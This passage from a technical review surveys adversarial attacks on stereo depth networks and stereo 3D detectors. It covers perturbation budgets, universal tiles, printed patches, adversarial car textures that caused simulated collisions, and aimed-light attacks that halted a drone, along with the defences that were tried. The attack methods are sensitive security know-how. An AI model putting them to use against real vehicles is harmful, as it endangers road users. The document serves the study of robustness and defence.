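These perturbations are much less effective on networks other than the one they were made for, particularly on AANet. The weaker one-step attack transferred better. Perturbations made on DeepPruner raised PSMNet's error to 55% with one step but only 31% with 40, probably because many steps fit the perturbation to the details of one network. Wong and colleagues recovered some of the lost effect by randomly shrinking and padding the images during the attack, so that the perturbation could not depend on exact pixel positions.

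Perturbations built on AANet transferred best in this test. Wong and colleagues suggest that this is because those perturbations target two-dimensional convolutions, which all three networks have, whereas perturbations built on the other two also target three-dimensional convolutions, which AANet lacks. On the 2012 images, however, perturbations built on PSMNet generally transferred best, so this explanation may not always hold.

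The 40-step attack was also too slow to keep up with a moving car, which captures several image pairs every second. It took about 30 seconds per pair on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Wong and colleagues tried reusing a perturbation on the next pair in the sequence and found that the network still got parts of the sky and vegetation wrong, but they had no true disparities to measure the effect. They concluded that the attacks were not feasible in practice, since an attacker would also need the network and its loss function.

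### The same change in both views

Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021), in *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, objected that separate perturbations break photometric consistency. A pattern painted on a matt wall looks the same to both cameras, so no painter could produce the changes that Wong and colleagues used. Their alternative, stereo-constrained PGD, uses a single perturbation map P for both images:

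I′_L(x, y) = I_L(x, y) + P(x − D(x, y), y)

I′_R(x, y) = I_R(x, y) + P(x, y)

I_L and I_R are the two images, and D(x, y) is the true disparity of the left pixel at column x and row y, so its match in the right image is at column x − D(x, y). Both pixels receive the same value from P. When a matcher subtracts one from the other, the perturbation cancels:

[I_L(x) + P(x − D)] − [I_R(x − D) + P(x − D)] = I_L(x) − I_R(x − D)

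The attack does not change pixels that show parts of the scene only one camera can see. It starts with P at zero and takes 20 steps of 0.01, each in the direction that increases the average disparity error, and clips P to the budget after every step.

The constraint makes the attack harder. If the attacker perturbs the two images separately, a simple matcher that compares raw pixel patches needs the true match's difference to be 4ε smaller than any other candidate's. Under the constraint, the true match's difference doesn't change as long as the disparity is constant across the patch, so a margin of 2ε is enough.

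Cheng, Wu and Healey, in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, the 2022 version of the work, draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that a network that had really learned to match should do at least as well after such a change, since the perturbation puts the same extra detail in both views. The networks did far worse:

| Network | Unaltered images | Same change in both views, ε = 0.03 | Same change in both views, ε = 0.06 | Separate changes, ε = 0.03 |
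|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.16% | 54.80% | 83.68% | 89.91% |
| GANet | 0.10% | 29.94% | 68.70% | 79.11% |
| LEAStereo | 0.42% | 29.09% | 63.61% | 64.31% |

The figures are the percentage of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 3 pixels, without the extra 5% condition of the D1 error. The budgets are presumably on the 0 to 1 scale. Cheng and colleagues used the central 240 by 384 pixels of all 200 KITTI training pairs, which include images the networks were trained on. This helps explain the very low errors on unaltered images, and means the numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Wong and colleagues.

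The constraint weakens the attack, reducing GANet's error from 79% to 30% at the same budget. But these figures count a pixel as wrong only if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels. That is lenient for object detection, where an error of a third of a pixel is enough to misplace a car 30 metres away. With a 1-pixel threshold, the constrained attack with the smaller budget made between 71% and 85% of pixels wrong.

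The argument that the networks "do not learn to match well" is slightly overstated, because a perturbation can remove detail as well as add it. If the texture of a stretch of asphalt varies by less than ε, the attacker can cancel it in both views, leaving a blank surface that even a perfect matcher couldn't match. But this can't easily explain errors on strongly textured surfaces, where a perturbation of 8 grey levels out of 255 leaves most of the detail in place.

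A constrained perturbation is closer to a real object than two separate perturbations are, but it still covers every surface that both cameras can see, including the road and the trees, and the attacker calculates it for one image pair using the true disparities. Cheng and colleagues therefore also confined the changes to patches of 40 by 40 pixels on fairly flat surfaces in ten scenes, with a budget of 0.03 and 100 steps. The share of wrong pixels across the whole image rose from 0.21% to 4.46% for PSMNet, from 0.12% to 9.09% for GANet and from 0.69% to 6.18% for LEAStereo. One patch covers less than 2% of even a cropped image, so the errors seem to spread well beyond it, possibly through cost aggregation.

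### One pattern for every scene

Both of these attacks need a new calculation for each image pair. In 2022, Berger, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, replaced this with one pair of faint images that an attacker can add to any stereo pair. They built it by going through KITTI driving images one pair at a time:

v ← clip_ε(v + clip_α(g))

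Here v is the perturbation for one of the two cameras, g is the gradient of the loss for the current image, and α limits how much a single pair can change the result. The attack did not need true disparities because it used the network's output on the unaltered images as the correct answer.

Berger and colleagues' main idea was to repeat a small tile across the image. A 64 by 64 tile fits into a 256 by 640 image 40 times, and they averaged the gradient over all 40 positions before each update. Because the same tile has to work at every position, it can't depend on the road being at the bottom of the image and the sky at the top, as a full-size perturbation can.

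When pixel changes were limited to 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale, tiles built for each network raised the D1 error on KITTI's 2015 images from 1.47% to 48.43% for AANet, from 1.28% to 52.74% for DeepPruner and from 4.25% to 87.72% for PSMNet. The paper's abstract gives the increase as "from 1% to as much as 87%", which combines the starting error of AANet or DeepPruner with the final error of PSMNet. With a limit of 0.005, the three errors were 7.62%, 8.90% and 28.97%, and at 0.002 the tiles had almost no effect.

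On AANet, the fixed tile caused more error than the one-step attack that Wong and colleagues tailored to each image (48% against 42%), but less than their 40-step attack. It also transferred to other networks better than either attack. A tile built on AANet raised DeepPruner's error to 52.66% and PSMNet's to 61.66%, while the 40-step perturbations built on AANet raised them to only 22% and 48%. A pattern that has to work on many scenes probably can't rely as much on features specific to one network.

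The tile also worked on synthetic images. Berger and colleagues took the tile they had built for AANet on KITTI and added it to images from FlyingThings3D, a dataset of everyday objects flying through space. They used versions of the three networks trained on synthetic images, so both the scenes and the networks' parameters differed from those used to build the tile. The D1 errors were 46% for AANet, 35% for DeepPruner and 32% for PSMNet, compared with 36%, 23% and 25% for a full-size perturbation. This is good evidence that the weakness isn't specific to one dataset, but it covers the same three architectures as before.

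With the perturbations, the networks placed scenes much too close. The most common predicted disparity rose from about 2 pixels to about 50, which reduces the estimated depth from roughly 100 metres to 4 at an image width of 640 pixels. This may be partly due to the attack rather than the networks. If a pixel's true disparity is 2, the prediction can be too low by at most 2, but too high by almost 190 in a network that considers disparities up to 192. An attack that maximises the total error will therefore push distant points closer. The result doesn't show whether an attacker could make a nearby car look farther away, which might be more dangerous.

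None of the four attacks was designed to produce a particular wrong disparity. The supplement to *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations* (2022) notes that attackers can steer a single-image depth network towards a 3D scene of their choice. With two images, the evidence in textured areas limits this control, but how much remains is an open question.

Errors were also lower on objects than on their surroundings. Berger and colleagues found D1 errors of 73% for sky and 59% for vegetation, but only 17% for cars and 14% for trucks. They attribute the difference to large uniform areas, where there is little to match. Errors averaged over the whole image therefore overstate the errors on the objects a detector looks for. However, a car pixel that passes the D1 test can still be misplaced by several metres.

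Berger and colleagues suggest that someone could print the pattern on a filter and place it over a camera lens. They did not build one, and a pattern that close to the lens would be badly out of focus. Putting the pattern into the scene doesn't seem to work either. *DepthVanish* (2025) reused the perturbations from Berger's paper and from Wong and colleagues as patches in a scene and found them ineffective. This isn't surprising, since small changes confined to a patch affect far fewer pixels than changes across two whole images.

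### Pushing the left and right features apart

Berger and colleagues also compared feature vectors inside the networks. Matching points in the left and right images normally have similar vectors, but when the images are perturbed, those vectors become less alike in deeper layers. A difference too faint to see in the pixels thus becomes large enough to change the match.

Wang, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*, turned this observation into an attack. They take the feature maps F_L and F_R from one layer of the network and shift the right map by the disparity, so that matching points line up. They then add a term to the loss that grows as the two maps become less alike:

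ℓ = ℓ_d + λ · (1 − cos(F_L, F_R shifted))

ℓ_d is the usual disparity loss, λ sets the weight of the new term, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attacker maximises ℓ with FGSM or its many-step version. As in the first attack, each image gets its own perturbation, so nothing preserves photometric consistency.

Wang and colleagues tested AANet, DeepPruner and CREStereo, a newer network that refines its disparity estimate repeatedly from coarse to fine. These are the D1 errors on KITTI's 2015 images:

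| Network | Unaltered images | One step, disparity loss only | One step, with feature term | Many steps, disparity loss only | Many steps, with feature term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.11% | 34.36% | 65.41% | 82.77% | 99.47% |
| DeepPruner | 1.13% | 56.76% | 51.62% | 100% | 100% |
| CREStereo | 2.92% | 7.80% | 14.33% | 82.77% | 93.68% |

The new term helps most against AANet and CREStereo and makes little difference to DeepPruner, which was already easy to attack. The paper's abstract reports a 219% larger average error than earlier attacks, a figure that comes from CREStereo, whose average error rose from 26 to 84 pixels. The gain matters less for object detection, because an error of 26 pixels already puts a car far from its true position.

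Attacks on early layers were the most effective. When Wang and colleagues attacked CREStereo in one step using only the feature term, the D1 error was 18% with the earliest of three layers and 6% with the latest. They suggest that an early mismatch carries through to all the later layers. But feature similarity doesn't fully explain the results. Attacking the earliest layer reduced the average similarity by 29% in CREStereo, 21% in DeepPruner and 10% in AANet, yet CREStereo had the lowest disparity error of the three. Its repeated refinement may correct some of the damage, as Wang and colleagues suspect.

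The black-box version needs no stereo network. It runs both images through ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and calculates a perturbation that makes the classifier's features for the two images less similar. Early layers of different networks detect similar things, such as edges, so the perturbation should also disturb a stereo network. The attack works, but its effect is modest. Wang and colleagues report that it raised AANet's D1 error by 507%, from 1.11% to about 6.7%, DeepPruner's to about 6.8% and CREStereo's to about 5.2%. Using a random half of the feature channels worked slightly better on AANet and DeepPruner, raising both errors to just under 8%.

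The method also requires more information than the term "black-box" suggests. The attacker needs a disparity map of the scene to align the left and right features. An attacker without a stereo network to produce the map would have to get it from LiDAR or some other measurement.

### The budgets on one scale

The attacks differ in how much they can change the pixels and in what the attacker has to know. The table gives the limits on pixel changes in grey levels, assuming that Cheng and colleagues' values are on a 0 to 1 scale.

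| Attack | Budget, 0 to 1 scale | Budget, 0 to 255 scale | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, separate changes | 0.002 to 0.02 | 0.5 to 5.1 | A stereo network and the true disparities |
| Cheng and colleagues, same change in both views | 0.03 and 0.06 | 7.7 and 15.3 | A stereo network and the true disparities |
| Berger and colleagues, one pattern for all scenes | 0.002 to 0.02 | 0.5 to 5.1 | A stereo network and a set of driving images |
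| Wang and colleagues, feature discrepancy | Not given in the main text | Not given in the main text | A disparity map, plus a stereo network or an image classifier |

The constrained attack's smaller budget is 1.5 times the largest budget used by either Wong and colleagues or Berger and colleagues, so part of the attack's effect on PSMNet comes from larger pixel changes. No one has published a comparison of all four attacks on the same networks with the same budget, so it's hard to say how much protection photometric consistency gives at a budget of 0.02, or whether the feature term would improve a universal pattern.

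### Have newer networks been tested?

The networks in these experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and matching networks have changed a lot since then. *FoundationStereo* (2025), for example, introduced a large network that works on new kinds of scenes without further training. No published study appears to have tested this network or PromptStereo with small perturbations across the whole image, so the error rates above may not apply to current systems.

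*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt at a standard test. The benchmark includes FGSM, PGD and three related attacks, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale). It covers only four networks (GWCNet, CFNet, STTR and a lighter version of STTR), all from 2019 to 2021. For KITTI, Agnihotri and colleagues could find trained versions of just two of them. Their main experiments test noise, blur and weather, and they leave newer networks to future work.

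Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, tested a different kind of attack on more recent designs, including MonSter, MoCha-Stereo and LightStereo. They optimised the pixels of a clearly visible patch, 150 by 300 pixels, that looked the same to both cameras and had to work across many scenes. They built patches on each of nine networks and tested them on the other eight, which gave 72 pairings. Patches that targeted the extracted features, with a loss much like that of Wang and colleagues, transferred poorly in 61 of the 72. Patches that targeted the cost volume transferred poorly in 66, and those that targeted either cost aggregation or the final disparity did so in all 72.

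This casts doubt on the idea that pixel-level attacks transfer easily between stereo networks. It doesn't directly contradict Berger and colleagues, since their pattern covered both images completely and didn't have to look the same to both cameras. Liu and colleagues also used a wider range of architectures, and networks may now have less in common than PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet did.

The closest evidence for how PromptStereo would fare against an attacker who has its parameters probably comes from CREStereo, which also refines its disparity estimate in repeated steps. CREStereo held up well against one-step attacks but failed on more than 80% of pixels under many-step attacks. Newer networks are unlikely to resist a many-step attack just because they are more accurate, though the single-image knowledge in some of them could make them more or less vulnerable.

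Testing this would take little computing time. *FoundationStereo* reports a run time of 0.7 seconds per KITTI-sized image pair on an A100 graphics card. If calculating the gradient adds about twice that, a 40-step attack would take about a minute and a half per pair, or less than five hours for KITTI's 200 training pairs, provided the calculation fits in the card's memory.

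## Physical objects and light that deceive two cameras

A physical attack puts something in front of the cameras, such as a printed board, a painted car or a beam of light. To deceive a stereo system, the same object has to mislead from two viewpoints at once instead of one, and its real position determines how far it shifts between the two images.

### What a painted surface can do to two views

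Wong and colleagues spoiled the correct match by digitally changing the two camera images separately. A pattern printed on a matt board can't do this because it looks nearly the same in both images. It can only make a wrong match look equally good, or leave so little detail that no match stands out.

Repetition is the obvious way to create good wrong matches, and it happens by accident too. Suppose a fence stands at depth Z and has a bar every p metres. If a matcher pairs each bar with the one next to it, the disparity is wrong by fp/Z pixels and the calculated depth is

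Z′ = Z · B / (B − p) or Z · B / (B + p)

depending on which neighbour it picks. With KITTI's baseline of 0.54 metres, a fence 20 metres away with bars 12 centimetres apart would appear at 25.7 or 16.4 metres. The focal length cancels out but the baseline doesn't, so the same pattern produces different errors on vehicles with different camera spacing.

A network has other evidence for choosing between the possible matches. The ends of the fence and the ground beneath it match in only one way, and cost aggregation spreads that information across the bars. A successful attack must also overcome this evidence.

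In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) found that an adversarial texture designed for a single viewpoint had almost no effect on a stereo pair. They optimised a texture for a car twice, once with the correct viewpoint for each camera and once with the left camera's viewpoint for both. When they tested both textures on a stereo pair with the correct viewpoints, the first changed the estimated depth of 57% of the car's pixels and the second changed only 2%.

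### Patches with regular gaps

Berger and colleagues' universal tile raised error rates sharply when it covered both images, but it had little effect as a patch. *DepthVanish*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, found that plain repeated textures generally have little effect as patches. It digitally placed one in KITTI scenes at a true distance of 7 metres. RAFT-Stereo, a network that refines its disparity estimate in repeated steps, calculated its distance as 7.1 metres.

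Regular gaps between the repeats made the patch much more effective. With the best arrangement tested, RAFT-Stereo estimated that the same patch was 14.1 metres away, and that a patch 23 metres away was more than 40 metres away. The paper does not explain why gaps help. One plausible reason is that they break the patch into many small, identical pieces, so a network is less likely to treat it as a single surface whose depth it can infer from the outer edge.

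Fixed gaps worked poorly at close range and from some angles, so the full method optimises the gaps and the texture together. The target disparity is zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. Two additional loss terms favour clear shapes over fine noise.

The researchers tested the result on 40 KITTI image pairs with the patch 5 metres away. They counted a pixel as fooled only if it failed the D1 test and its disparity was low enough to make the surface appear several times farther away than it was. By this measure, the optimised patch fooled 97% of pixels for DeepPruner, 92% for STTR, a transformer-based network, and 55% for PSMNet. With fixed gaps, the figures were 55%, 5% and 3%. Perturbations from the two earlier digital attacks, reused as patches, fooled between 2% and 8%.

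PSMNet resisted this patch better than DeepPruner did, although PSMNet was the weakest network in Wong and colleagues' tests of faint changes across the whole image. Resistance to such changes is therefore a poor guide to resistance to a visible patch.

The errors were also large. RAFT-Stereo's average error on the patch was 66 pixels, and a surface 5 metres away has a disparity of about 78 pixels with KITTI's cameras. If every pixel of a patch at that distance had that error in the direction the attack intended, the patch would appear to be about 33 metres away.

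The evidence from printed patches is weaker. In the first physical test, the researchers photographed the left and right views one after the other with a single phone. The networks generally placed the patch too far away, but the errors were smaller than in the digital test, which the researchers attribute to changes in lighting and imprecise photography. They then tested patches on an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera whose matching software they had not used to design them. Patches designed using five different networks all disturbed the camera's depth map, and rotating a patch did not remove the effect.

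These physical results are depth-map images without error rates, so they show that the attack can work outside a computer but not how often or how strongly. *DepthVanish* tests no defences. It suggests adversarial training, combining sensors and checking for implausible jumps in depth, and acknowledges that its results may overstate the danger to hardened systems.

### Searching over appearance instead of pixels

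Liu and colleagues developed similar patches using a different method. As described above, the patches they optimised pixel by pixel for each of the four matching steps rarely worked on other networks. They tried several standard remedies, including optimising on several networks at once and attacking all four steps together, but none helped much.

PatchHunter searches for a patch's visual attributes instead of optimising its pixels. It uses nine attributes, such as shape, colour and blur, which give about 44,000 combinations. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, chooses a combination and receives a reward equal to the share of pixels inside the patch for which the network's output is wrong. The search takes about 800 attempts and needs the network's outputs but not its parameters. If the target network isn't available, the attacker can use a substitute.

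When the agent could query the target, its patches produced D1 errors of 62% to 90% inside the patch on KITTI images that the search hadn't used. The patches also transferred better between networks. The table compares results for the 72 pairings in which a patch made for one of nine networks was tested on another. The pixel-optimised patches in the table are those aimed at feature extraction, which transferred best.

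| D1 error inside the patch | Pixel-optimised patches | Searched patches |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 85% of pairings | none |
| Above 50% | 3% of pairings | 60% of pairings |
| Above 70% | 1% of pairings | 29% of pairings |

Most of the winning patches combined repeated content with interruptions in the surface. Repetition gives the matcher several good candidates, and interruptions undermine the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar depths. Liu and colleagues say that all the winners shared these features, but their results include one patch without repetition and two without interruptions. Still, the interruptions resemble the gaps in *DepthVanish*, which is notable because one team optimised pixels and the other searched over a set of visual features.

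The patches also distorted the output of three hand-designed matchers, including ELAS. Learned components can't be the whole problem, then.

In the next tests, a car in the CARLA driving simulator approached a patch from 10 metres away to 2 metres. D1 errors inside the patch ranged from 41% to 76% when the search and the test used the same network. They stayed above 20% in heavy rain and fog, and when the patch was turned by 45 degrees.

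For the physical test, Liu and colleagues mounted industrial cameras on a small unmanned vehicle and drove it towards two printed patches. One had the attributes that the search favoured, and the other was pixel-optimised, with repetition added to make it stronger. The researchers attacked two of the more recent networks, Mocha-Stereo and MonSter.

| Distance | D1 error, search-based patch | D1 error, pixel-optimised patch |
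|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 91% | 44% |
| 4–6 m | 67% | 7% |
| 6–8 m | 37% | 4% |
| 8–10 m | 22% | 8% |

The highest figures are the least useful for judging danger. With KITTI's cameras, a depth error of about 15 centimetres is enough to fail the D1 test at 3 metres, so some of the errors in the first row could be harmless. The effect is also weaker at longer distances, where a driver or planner has the most time to respond. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers 10 metres in 1.2 seconds.

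The vehicle had no LiDAR to measure true depths, so Liu and colleagues coloured in the patches by hand on the recorded images, ran the same networks on the edited images and used the output as reference depths. This is reasonable for a flat board in a distinctive colour, but any errors the networks make on the edited images are also in the reference depths.

They also tested two defences. The first, adversarial training with pixel-optimised patches, left PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo unable to produce usable disparity maps, even at a lower learning rate. Mocha-Stereo remained accurate on ordinary images but was still vulnerable to the searched patches.

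The second defence fine-tuned the networks on images containing random patches with the features that made the attack effective. The table gives the D1 errors after fine-tuning.

| Network | Ordinary images | Patches found before fine-tuning | Patches found after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 2.3% | 1.9% | 33.7% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 5.5% | 0.9% | 30.8% |
| Mocha-Stereo | 4.7% | 5.2% | 28.5% |

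The last column shows the results of an adaptive attack, in which the agent searched again with the fine-tuned network as its target. The defence reduced the error by more than half but didn't stop the attack. It looks more effective in the middle column, which covers only the old patches. Those patches had caused errors above 70% before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues considered training against the full search as well, but 800 attempts for every training batch would have been far too slow.

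### A texture for the whole vehicle

A flat patch covers only part of an object and is hard to see from the side. Zhao and colleagues instead designed a texture for the whole surface of a car. They took KITTI image pairs containing a car and used a 3D detector to find its position, size and heading. They then replaced the car with a 3D model, rendered separately from each camera's real viewpoint. Because the rendering is differentiable, gradients from the stereo network's output could pass back to the texture.

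Attacks that push an object's depth towards infinity can leave a car-shaped hole in the depth map. The texture by Zhao and colleagues aims to give the car the same depth as the background next to it, an approach they call a merging attack. The lower part of a car is close to the road behind it, while the upper part may be far in front of the scenery, so the loss treats the two parts separately:

L_merge = (d_car,top − d_background,top)² + (d_car,bottom − d_background,bottom)²

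Each d is an average over its region. Other terms keep the colours printable and the texture smooth. The optimisation also varies the lighting and adds noise to imitate bad weather.

In CARLA, Zhao and colleagues compared the texture with two earlier patches. One came from Cheng and colleagues, whose stereo-constrained attack appeared in the previous section. The other, made for static scenes, came from *Physical Attack for Stereo Matching* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2024). In the table, "visible pixels" are the car's pixels whose estimated values differ clearly from the background's, and the ranges cover five stereo networks.

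| Surface of the car | Visible pixels | Pixels whose depth changed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 57–79% | 1–9% | 0% |
| Static-scene patch | 41–50% | 9–15% | 7–15% |
| Stereo-constrained patch | 44–61% | 8–18% | 4–17% |
| Whole-car texture | 6–8% | 55–60% | 62–76% |

The advantage over the patches is large, and it held from every side of the car and at simulated distances of 3 to 20 metres. But the paper counts a pixel as visible only if its value differs from the background's by more than 20, and it gives no unit. Its formulas suggest the unit is pixels of disparity. If so, with KITTI's cameras, a car that the network places at 14 metres would count as hidden in front of a background at 40 metres, even though it would still be obvious to a planner.

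The collision rates are therefore more persuasive than the depth figures. They come from simulations using Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. When the car ahead had ordinary paint, the simulated vehicle slowed down and changed lane, but when the car had the adversarial texture, the vehicle kept its speed and lane and hit it from behind. The main text doesn't state how many runs the percentages represent, how Apollo turned the depth maps into obstacles, or which other sensors contributed. The results therefore can't be attributed to the failure of a particular 3D detector.

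The textures also transferred between networks. One built on PSMNet left 8.7% of the car's pixels visible to GANet, which has a similar structure, and 12.8% visible to the less similar RAFT-Stereo. Liu and colleagues found that pixel-optimised patches transferred poorly. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a whole car has much more surface to alter than a patch does, and the two teams measured success differently.

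A second version of the texture was designed to make the car appear closer instead, so that the vehicle behind would brake suddenly. It changed the estimated depth of 41% to 46% of the car's pixels. The paper reports no collision rates for this version.

In a physical test, Zhao and colleagues applied the merging texture to a 1:30 model car and took 300 image pairs with two phones. Between 7% and 10% of the model's pixels remained visible, compared with 40% to 56% for ordinary paint. The listed distances of 12 and 24 metres are presumably scaled up, since the model is only about 15 centimetres long. At that scale, KITTI's baseline would be 1.8 centimetres, which would be difficult to achieve with two phones. The main text doesn't give the spacing between the phones. Zhao and colleagues tested no defences, and no one appears to have tested the texture on a full-size car.

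### False obstacles made of light

Light aimed at a lens can look different to each camera because it isn't part of any surface. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021; published at USENIX Security 2022) used this to attack stereo cameras without any knowledge of their software.

The attack points two light sources at the pair of cameras. Each camera can record a different source as the brighter one, and the matcher may then wrongly pair these two bright spots. If this pairing has a larger disparity than the correct one, a false surface appears close to the cameras. Strong light also reflects inside a lens and leaves fainter spots elsewhere in the image, which the matcher can mismatch in the same way.

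Zhou and colleagues tested two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI drone that uses stereo vision to avoid obstacles. They created false depths from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. The drone reported nonexistent obstacles at distances between 0.5 and 16 metres. In flight, it stopped even though the pilot was directing it forward, and it drifted off course in a mode that steers around obstacles.

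The attack also worked on neural networks. Zhou and colleagues recorded images from two versions of the attack and ran them through DispNet, PSMNet and AANet. False depth appeared in every combination except AANet with the fainter lens reflections, which AANet's aggregation step may have smoothed away.

The attacker had only coarse control over the result. Zhou and colleagues write that most measured depths matched their geometric model, but for one variant the model predicted about 1 metre at several distances while the drone reported more than 10 metres. Bright surroundings, high speed and altitude could defeat the attack, and the drone flew at only 1 metre per second in the tests that varied the weather. The attack still worked in daytime, though its range fell by about half, so Liu and colleagues' claim that it works reliably only in low light is too strong.

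Zhou and colleagues tried two defences:

- **Infrared depth sensing:** One of the cameras can project an infrared pattern and combine the depth it measures with the stereo estimate. The false obstacle still appeared in every test with this feature switched on, probably because the attacking light drowned out the pattern.
- **Polarising filters:** These reduced glare from the sun and other strong lights but did not stop light aimed straight at the lens or the reflections inside it.

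They also suggest looking for overexposed pixels and adding lens hoods, though a hood narrows the view and can't block a light in front of the camera. They expect that combining the cameras with LiDAR could defeat the attack, but did not test this combination.

Scratches on a camera cover create a similar mismatch without an attacker present at the time. Most experiments by He and colleagues used single-camera models, but an appendix describes a test on an Intel RealSense stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over only one of its two cameras. Where the scratch produced a streak of light, the stereo camera reported a solid surface about 2 metres away, although the real one was 21 metres away.

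The matcher did not reject the streak even though the second image was clean. This result comes from one camera and one scene, and the paper gives no success rate. He and colleagues tested their defences only on a single-camera depth model. Software that removes lens flare reduced the error without eliminating it. Adversarial training failed once they redesigned the scratches for the retrained model. At night, the attack shifted the retrained model's distance estimates for vehicles 33.5% closer, on top of its error without an attack, compared with 32.4% before retraining.

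### How close these tests come to a 3D detector

The table compares the five attacks. "Printed" includes tests with a camera and a real object, and the distances are from the cameras to the object or light source.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Kind of test | Distance | 3D detector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with gaps | Parameters of a stereo network, not necessarily the target | Digital and printed | 5–21 m, digital | No |
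| Searched patch | Outputs of the target or a substitute | Digital, simulated and printed | 2–10 m | No |
| Whole-car texture | Parameters of a stereo network, not necessarily the target | Simulated, and printed on a scale model | 3–30 m, simulated | Unclear; driving software, but no detection score |
| Aimed light | A clear view of both lenses | Digital, simulated and physical | Up to 15 m | No; obstacle avoidance on a drone |
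| Scratched cover | Earlier access to the camera | Physical, one stereo test | 21 m, stereo test | Single-camera detectors only |

None of these studies reports AP3D, and false depth affects a detector differently from a drone's obstacle avoidance. The drone reacts to any surface that seems too close, but a detector draws a box only around something it classifies as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. A patch of false depth over empty road might therefore stop a drone without creating a ghost object in a detector's output.

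Depth errors on a real car are more worrying. StereoDETR and DDStereo each read a car's depth at a single point. If a patch with gaps covered that point and doubled the estimated distance, as it did for RAFT-Stereo at 7 metres, the predicted box would miss the car entirely. DSGN combines evidence from the whole object, so a patch on part of a car might do less harm. A texture over the whole car could affect either design and could also stop the detector from recognising the car. These predictions are based on how the detectors work. Researchers have tested a patch on Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, but only digitally.

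Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also tested defences on stereo depth rather than on detectors, and none stopped the attack it was tested against. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, surveyed more than 500 papers on the safety of robots, vehicles and similar systems. Their tables list *DoubleStar* as the only attack on stereo depth, omitting the patches and the car texture, and include no defence for any kind of depth estimation.

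## Attacks on complete stereo detectors and their effect on driving

Only one published study seems to have attacked complete stereo 3D detectors and measured the effect on path planning. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) gave attacked image pairs to Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, passed their predicted boxes to a motion planner, and checked whether it could find a safe path. Faint changes to every pixel severely lowered the detection score but had little effect on driving. A small patch barely lowered Stereo R-CNN's score but left the planner unable to find a path in over 40% of scenes when the task was to stay in lane.

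### From boxes to a planned path

The study used 600 scenes from KITTI's object detection dataset, each a single image pair. Both detectors had already been trained on KITTI's usual training set of 3,712 images.

A planner needs more information than the positions of the detected boxes, so Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers to help supply it. One classifies each detected object as moving or not, with 98.3% accuracy on validation scenes. The other classifies the road as a street or a highway, with 94.6% accuracy. They then assigned each moving vehicle, including the one the planner controls, a random starting speed of 22 to 29 km/h on streets or 40 to 47 km/h on highways.

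The planner uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to join short ready-made movements into a path around the boxes. Its goal lies 15 metres ahead, either in the same lane or in the lane to the left or right. The success rate is the share of scenes in which the planner finds any path, and the collision rate is the share of those paths that lead to a collision. Together they give the main measure:

safe driving rate = success rate × (1 − collision rate)

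Even with the true boxes, this rate was only 98.0% for keeping lane, 89.7% for moving left and 85.2% for moving right. On unaltered images, it was 95.8%, 87.7% and 83.0% with DSGN's boxes, and 95.3%, 87.0% and 82.1% with Stereo R-CNN's. The two detectors are within one percentage point of each other on all three manoeuvres, although their AP3D for moderate cars is 52.98% and 38.20%. Even without an attack, the driving test is not very sensitive to the accuracy that KITTI measures.

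Zhang and colleagues don't report how the planner would score if it received no boxes at all. In scenes where the next 15 metres are empty, the planner would still drive safely without them, so it's hard to know how low the safe driving rate could fall when a detector misses everything.

### Faint changes to every pixel

The first attack is a form of PGD that raises the detector's loss, measured against the true boxes. It takes one to four steps, each changing pixel values by an α of 0.4 or 1, so the total change is between 0.4 and 4, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale. The smallest change is below the smallest budget that Wong and colleagues used against stereo matching. Rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase it, so an attacker would have to apply it inside the vehicle's software, after the image has been decoded.

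That single weak step cut DSGN's AP3D from 70.94% to 21.99% for easy cars, from 52.98% to 14.45% for moderate ones, and from 47.29% to 13.96% for hard ones. After three such steps, DSGN's score was almost zero. The table shows how the weakest attack (one step of 0.4) and the strongest (four steps of 1) affected driving.

| Detector and manoeuvre | Safe driving: no attack | Weakest | Strongest | Collision rate: no attack | Weakest | Strongest |
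|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, move left | 87.7% | 87.7% | 86.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| DSGN, keep lane | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| DSGN, move right | 83.0% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Stereo R-CNN, move left | 87.0% | 87.4% | 79.2% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Stereo R-CNN, keep lane | 95.3% | 94.9% | 87.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Stereo R-CNN, move right | 82.1% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 11.3% |

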